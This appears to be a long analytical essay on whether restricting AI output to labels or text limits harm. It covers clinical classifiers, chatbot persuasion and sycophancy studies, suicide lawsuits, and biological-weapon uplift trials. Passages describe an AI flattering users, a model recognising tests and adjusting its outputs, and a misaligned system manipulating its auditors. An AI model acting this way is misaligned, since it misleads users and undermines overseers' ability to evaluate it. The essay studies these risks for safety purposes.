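A doctor can catch a classifier's mistakes only if they can still do the task themselves. The first direct evidence that regular use of AI might erode this ability came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

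Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced detection software in late 2021. The software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI, 795 from the three months before the software was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, and the drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

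In the same later period, the detection rate with AI was 25.3 per cent. This was higher than the 22.4 per cent without AI, but both rates were below the 28.4 per cent that the doctors had achieved before the software arrived. Anyone who compared only the later examinations would miss this decline and conclude that the software helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in earlier randomised trials may have come from doctors doing worse on the examinations without AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had been using AI.

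The study has other weaknesses. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change.

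*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among inexperienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after its removal. Among experienced doctors, it went from 28.3 to 26.7 to 27.2 per cent. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

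The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the software is gone. The Polish situation is more relevant to judging doctors as a safeguard, because a doctor who reviews a classifier's output is still using it. But the safeguard depends on doctors catching the software's mistakes while it is running, and neither study measured how well they do that.

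### Results without a specialist

Some diagnostic classifiers do not advise a doctor. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs. The software's output is either a referral to an eye specialist or an instruction to retest the patient in a year, and no specialist checks it first.

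The main trial, which Sánchez summarises, had 900 participants with diabetes. The system's sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and its specificity was 90.7 per cent. At those rates, if 100 of every 1,000 patients had the eye disease, the system would find about 87 of them, miss 13 and send 84 people without it to a specialist. The 13 would go home for a year without a specialist examining their eyes. This may still be better than not using the system, since many of them might otherwise have had no eye examination at all.

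Doctors can also keep reviewing a classifier's output without effectively checking it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was running in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that in a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors could ignore any alert, but they saw the alerts one patient at a time and had no way to notice the cases the model never flagged.

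### When the law treats advice as a decision

Legislators and courts have had to decide how much difference it makes that software only advises. In the United States, the main issue is whether the software counts as a medical device. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains the four conditions that the software must meet:

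1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

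A classifier that reads scans fails the first condition, so it remains a medical device even if a doctor makes every decision. The fourth condition addresses automation bias. The FDA thinks people rely on software more when they have to act quickly, and are then unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It therefore does not intend to enforce its device rules against certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from ordinary records, but it does intend to regulate a version that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours, even though both give a doctor a risk estimate to read.

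According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA has also relaxed its requirement that exempt software offer a list of treatment options. It now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A list encourages doctors to compare options, but it gives little protection if they always choose the first item.

The European Union's AI Act focuses more on how much a system influences a decision. It treats certain listed uses as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and places extra duties on companies that supply systems for those uses. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task,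 preparatory work for an assessment, or polishing work that a person has already finished, so leaving the final decision to a person is not enough. A system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their health, behaviour or finances, can never use the exemption.

The exemption in Article 6(3) applies only to the listed uses. The 2024 Act has a separate rule for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so a hospital's image classifier cannot normally rely on the exemption. In 2026 the EU amended the Act and gave companies more time. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) reports that the European Commission has also issued draft guidelines on classifying systems under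 Article 6.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sent it to banks, which decided whether to lend. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. European data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

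The Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score. Otherwise, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the agency could say that it only supplied a number, and the bank could not explain how the agency had calculated it. The same reasoning suits medicine. If a clinic's staff almost always stop investigating when the software prints "benign", it is hard to argue that the software only gives advice.

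### What limits the danger

The classifier's narrow capability rules out a catastrophe, while the doctor's presence protects patients from some mistakes. Two systems already in use illustrate this. IDx-DR has no specialist to check its results, yet at worst it can miss eye disease or refer healthy people. The MASAI software marks areas on an image as well as giving a score, but this richer output gives it no way to cause a disaster.

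Narrow capability also makes a system easier to test. A mammogram classifier does one task, and researchers can eventually find out which women had cancer, so a trial can measure its error rate before a whole country adopts it. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform, because nobody can list them all. But this advantage helps only if someone runs the test, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis model before that happened.

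A narrow system can still harm many people. Sánchez describes a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. American health systems apply algorithms of this type to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used past spending on a patient's care as a measure of how ill they were. Because hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, it selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A doctor reviewing one patient's score could not have seen the problem, because it came from the developers' choice of what to predict.

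These protections would change if a hospital replaced its classifier with a general-purpose model, which it may have good reason to do as such models overtake specialised ones. Even if a misaligned general-purpose model could output only the same two labels, it might be able to identify a patient from their records, or recognise when it was being tested, and adjust its labels accordingly.

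## Text-only chatbots and the people who read them

Unlike an image classifier, which only gives a doctor a label, a text-only chatbot can argue, flatter and give advice on almost any subject, and the person reading is often alone and not an expert. Such a system is harmless only if readers ignore its bad output. We now have a good deal of evidence on whether they do. Some comes from experiments with tens of thousands of people, and some, which is much harder to interpret, comes from lawsuits over deaths.

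### How far a conversation moves opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested chatbots on 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a stance on one of 707 issues, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers measured a model's effect as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

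The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, and a version from August 2024 moved them by 8.6. Opinions shifted 41 per cent more among people who chatted with GPT-4o than among people who only read a 200-word message from it. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Giving the models personal information so they could tailor their arguments to each person, a commonly feared method of AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. The most effective of eight instructions, to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra checkable claim was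 associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Training a system specifically to persuade also made it more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download the Llama model, so the safeguards of large AI companies would not stop a determined propagandist.

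The most persuasive settings tended to be the least accurate. Hackenburg's team checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to use information and 78 per cent when it was given other instructions. The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people, because a Llama model told to make things up was no more convincing. More likely, models make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims quickly.

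### AI against champion debaters

A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders. It covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000.

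| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

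This output restriction did reduce a danger, though it limited only the quantity of text, not its form. Its weakness is that the slower AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion, and a company can run many thousands of copies of it at once.

Readers were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with readers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Professionals might do better, since the participants were ordinary people in a chat window with no particular reason to check anything. But most chatbot users are in much the same position.

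### From opinions to actions

Text-only chatbots can persuade people to act. This matters because defenders of these systems can reply that an opinion hurts nobody until somebody acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of AI conversations on signing real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Two experiments included 14,779 people in total. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

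Of the eight strategies the AI was instructed to use, supplying facts about the issue was the best at changing minds but the worst at getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, which suggests that the AI was better at getting sympathisers to act than at winning converts who would act. Somebody trying to stir up an existing group of extremists would not need to convert anyone.

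In the contest with human experts, some conversations were about giving to charity. Participants received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. The sums were small and the researchers had paid people to take part in the conversations. Nobody knows how well the results carry over to decisions with more at stake.

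### Why chatbots flatter their users

In all these experiments, somebody had told the AI to persuade people. The way developers train chatbots also leads them to influence people without being asked. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r. It learns scores such that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). The developers then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

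If raters choose between two equally good answers and pick the one that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time, the gap between the answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or ln 1.5. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 1.5^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, this is 1.5^10, or about 58. A chatbot that agreed with the user half the time before training would then agree 98 per cent of the time. Real training never reaches this ideal, but it can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot.

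Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that training on approval explicitly rewards answers for their effect on the people who judge them. They count sycophancy as a present-day example of misalignment. By contrast, Karnofsky's planner in the 2012 dispute over tool AI was safe partly because its score left out how the reader would react to the display. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to fawn on users. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

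Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is in 11 leading models. The models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the writer behaved badly, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time.

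The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. For half, the chatbot endorsed what they had done, about as often as commercial models do, and for the other half it did not. On a seven-point scale, the first group rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to make amends. In an exploratory analysis of letters participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who received flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

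Part of that gap may come from the comparison chatbot, which disapproved of what people had done. The experiments had no neutral version, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Cheng and colleagues also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so the effect on actual friendships is unknown. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that readers can protect themselves. Participants trusted the flattering chatbot more, rated its answers higher and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Telling them that an AI had written the advice lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its influence.

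### Delusions and suicides

Agreement from a chatbot can be dangerous for someone in a mental-health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users might be in one. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these figures come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, a group that overlaps with the other two.

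OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to count. If its detector wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those false alarms alone would equal two thirds of the suicide figure. The detector may also miss people who hide their distress. More importantly, the estimates do not separate people whom ChatGPT made worse from people who were already unwell, and it may have helped some of them.

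OpenAI also tested its models on a set of deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An automated grader found that 91 per cent of the updated GPT-5's replies met the company's guidelines, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. Clinicians who judged replies separately agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so the standard is somewhat uncertain. Both versions could only converse in text in these tests, so the improvement came from changing what the model was likely to write.

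The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. OpenAI denies this and argues that Adam's misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm.

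At the end of January 2026, a judge ordered that 13 such cases, including the Raines', be coordinated, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. In August another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Both steps were procedural, and neither judge decided whether ChatGPT had contributed to anyone's death.

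In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026) reports three other suits from that month: one over the suicide of a 15-year-old and two by people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic.

One case resembles the medical examples more closely. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer whose parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day schedule for stopping her epilepsy drug and told her not to mention the schedule to her doctor. If that is true, the chatbot's text kept the schedule from the expert who would have caught the mistake. OpenAI had not yet answered the claim in court when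 the article appeared.

Some of the alleged victims never used the chatbot, so they could not have protected themselves by closing it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and a lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his mental-health crisis. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a California judge ordered the publication of the killer's chat logs, with narrow redactions that include tactical advice on weapons.

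This kind of evidence does little to establish cause. Chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote to someone, but not what that person would have done without it. People may seek out a chatbot because they are already in despair. Lawsuits also come only from cases that ended badly, so they leave out anyone a chatbot talked out of suicide. A randomised trial could separate these possibilities, but no ethics committee would let researchers give suicidal people a chatbot expected to do harm. Chatbots have plausibly contributed to some deaths, given what Cheng and colleagues found in healthy people after a single conversation, but nobody knows how many.

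### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a chatbot can affect decisions about the chatbot. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested online, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app again on 13 February 2026.

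The GPT-4o case shows a gap in the argument that a text-only system is safe because people take all the actions, since those actions can include campaigning against switching the system off. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to recruit defenders, and some of the protesters preferred its writing style or had built their work around it. The protesters still won a delay from a company that was free to ignore them. A government that wanted to withdraw a popular model for safety reasons might face a much larger campaign that included voters.

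### Influence campaigns

Some people use chatbots to mislead the public. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write articles and social media comments in several languages. The company said that using its models had not meaningfully increased any of the operations' audiences. In August 2024 it banned accounts behind another Iranian operation, which had written about the American presidential election and other subjects. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI traced to that operation drew few or no likes, shares or comments.

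Chatbots make the writing cheaper, but an operator still has to find an audience. In their study of debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues note that identity checks on online platforms may keep even a very persuasive AI from reaching its targets. They also mention reports that covert operations now use AI to converse with members of the public. The 2025 experiments suggest that conversation is more persuasive than a written post, so the poor results of 2024 may not predict how later campaigns will perform.

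OpenAI's reports cover only operations it caught on its own service. An operator who ran a downloaded model, like the small Llama that Hackenburg's team made more persuasive, would not appear in the reports.

### Reasons to expect modest effects

The persuasion experiments probably overstate AI's effect on opinion in the real world. When the researchers who had tested AI against debaters contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If a campaign got one voter in a hundred to have such a conversation, which would be difficult because the typical one took 14 minutes, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points some months later.

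People also have firmer views on some questions than on others. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment on the 2024 American presidential election in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That shift could matter in a close election, but it is much smaller than the shifts on British policy questions, many of which participants had perhaps hardly thought about.

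Conversations with chatbots can also correct false beliefs. In experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, talking with an AI about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced their belief in it by about a fifth for at least two months. Later work by Costello and others found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A rule that kept chatbots from being persuasive would therefore prevent some good as well as harm. It would be better to target what determines which side they argue for and how accurate they are.

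People can stop reading whenever they like, and most do so constantly, but those who most need to stop may be the least inclined to. Participants in the 2025 experiments could have left with their full fee after two exchanges, but they stayed for seven on average. In Cheng's experiments, people preferred to return to the chatbot that distorted their judgement.

### What persuasion would need to cause a catastrophe

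Leaving aside help with weapons, the harms so far fall on individual readers and the people around them. Sycophancy pushes each user further towards what that user already thinks, so a quarrelling couple who both consult the same chatbot may each come away surer of being right. Because it pushes different users in different directions, it can do a lot of damage across a large population without moving that population towards any single outcome.

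A catastrophe would require many conversations to push people in the same direction, or a few to reach people who control something dangerous. The first is technically easy, because one model may talk to hundreds of millions of people, and its developer, or an aim the model acquired in training, could bias all of those conversations at once. The effect would have to last to change what a country does, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations keep it from fading. The bias would also have to go unnoticed by researchers, journalists and rival companies, who can ask several models the same question and compare the answers.

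Persuading a few powerful people wouldn't require a mass audience, but it would require much stronger persuasion. Signing a petition takes a minute, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing. An official who releases a dangerous pathogen or disables a safety system risks prison and usually needs colleagues to go along. No experiment has tested persuasion on anything close to that kind of decision, and it would be a mistake to predict such decisions from data on opinions about British policy.

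The most vulnerable readers may be those who decide whether an AI is safe. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that a misaligned system could influence the people auditing it. Writers on oracles worry about the same incentive to manipulate on a larger scale. Auditors read a lot of a model's output, and a single wrong approval could give the model more access or a wider release. They do have better tools than survey participants and good reason to be suspicious. One easy precaution is to leave the decision to somebody who has not talked to the model and who works from evidence they can check without asking another copy of it.

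## Chatbots and narrow design models as help with weapons

Limiting an AI to text for safety relies on a person to decline to act on bad output. A doctor would reject a classifier's mistake if they noticed it, but someone who wants to make a weapon is looking for the dangerous answer, and will check it, correct it and act on it. This user supplies the intent and does the physical work, so limiting the AI to text takes away only abilities that the user already has.

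Biological weapons dominate this debate. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, considers them the greatest concern because they could be so destructive and are so hard to defend against, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Successful biological attacks are very rare, partly because, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the few people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise or resources. The worry is that a chatbot could supply the expertise.

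Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reply that their chatbots' answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. To test that claim, researchers have to measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI than with their other resources alone. They usually give one group chatbots and the internet, give another group only the internet, and set both the same tasks. Two such studies appeared in February 2026, with very different results.

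### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which tests AI models and supplies data for them, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Ten participants, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, using chatbots for some tasks but not others. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task, either with or without chatbots.

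The tasks came from eight sets relevant to biosecurity. Some were multiple-choice questions about experiments that had gone wrong, and others were programming problems that could take up to 13 hours. Participants with AI access could consult several leading mid-2025 models and compare their answers.

Chatbots raised participants' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, so people with AI gave about three and a half times as many correct answers. The study's headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds, where the odds are p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of a correct answer. At 5 per cent accuracy, the odds are about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18 per cent.

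On a test of practical virology, beginners scored 5.1 per cent without AI and 27.7 per cent with it, while expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. However, the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison probably favours the beginners.

The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent by itself, and beginners with AI scored 25 per cent. In one task set, participants with AI scored 53 per cent and those without it scored 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a chatbot would have helped most with finding the key research paper, which both groups already had. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that result.

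### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether chatbots help beginners with physical laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

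Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their own materials from a stocked inventory.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them.

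| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only |
| Work | Written answers and code | Growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Result without AI | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% finished the core tasks |
| Result with AI | Over 17% of answers correct | 5.2% finished the core tasks |

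Other measures looked better for the chatbots. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

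That interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

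### Why the results differ

The simplest explanation is that the two studies measured different things. A chatbot can write most of a correct answer, but it cannot do the laboratory work. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners learn some techniques better by watching than by reading. Only the laboratory's cell-growing task can be compared directly with the computer study. AI multiplied the odds of success on that task by about 1.8, less than half the figure from the computer study.

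The models' answers were also part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often produced plausible but wrong answers. Experts can spot such answers, but beginners may spend weeks acting on them.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using the participants' chat logs and notebooks. In the DNA task, people had to choose materials and a method before they did anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones, only 29 used a workable combination in their final attempt, and 12 succeeded. The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29) instead of 21 per cent (12 of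 56). The higher figure is a best case, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands.

The same analysis found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If so, a new trial might find more uplift, and the 2025 result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

Smaller studies are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials. One from 2024, in which 15 teams planned attacks on paper, found no significant uplift. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group, but each group had only eight to ten people. Another Anthropic trial, with eight people in a laboratory, found no evidence of uplift.

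The AI company Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. This is a sensible test of how much one more release adds to the risk. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the results were not statistically significant and that one participant earned about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's combined score.

Even a precise measure of uplift would not show how much more likely an attack had become. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a fivefold uplift in a future trial to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate deserves some caution, because forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks in the 2025 trial, about five times the actual share.

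### Where developers draw the line

In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. They did not wait for a trial to prove that the models gave such help, which is reasonable when a single mistake could kill a great many people.

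Anthropic's safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose shortage holds back the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it was not certain. In June, Anthropic had written that an earlier version, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards.

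Anthropic tested its next model, Mythos 5.2, partly by having teams of experts use it on demanding research problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, but no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold. The blogger agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what result would have changed the decision.

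*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment by MCNAIR, raises a related concern that these judgements depend heavily on tests with human participants. Such tests are slow, and Anthropic has released new models every few months.

### Limits on form and limits on content

These companies all try to prevent misuse by limiting the content of their chatbots' output rather than its form. A limit on content rules out certain subjects or purposes, so a person or another AI has to judge what the words mean, whereas a simple program can enforce a limit on form without interpreting anything.

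Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to anyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations have to apply to use it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when a classifier blocks a biology request to Fable, an older model, Opus 5, answers it. Since both versions produce text, the protection comes from judging the request and vetting the customer.

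Filters that judge content let some dangerous requests through and block some harmless ones. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a classifier blocks 95 per cent of those requests and 1 per cent of all others. Out of ten million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Blocking so many harmless requests puts developers under pressure to loosen their filters. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, although it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

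The strength of these limits varies widely. *BioTIER* (2026) measures how reliably 52 models refuse risky biology requests. GPT-5 scored 73.4 per cent and the smaller GPT-5 mini 46.9 per cent. Most models answered every request on one of the risky themes. When the researchers retested four leading models about two months later, three had changed markedly.

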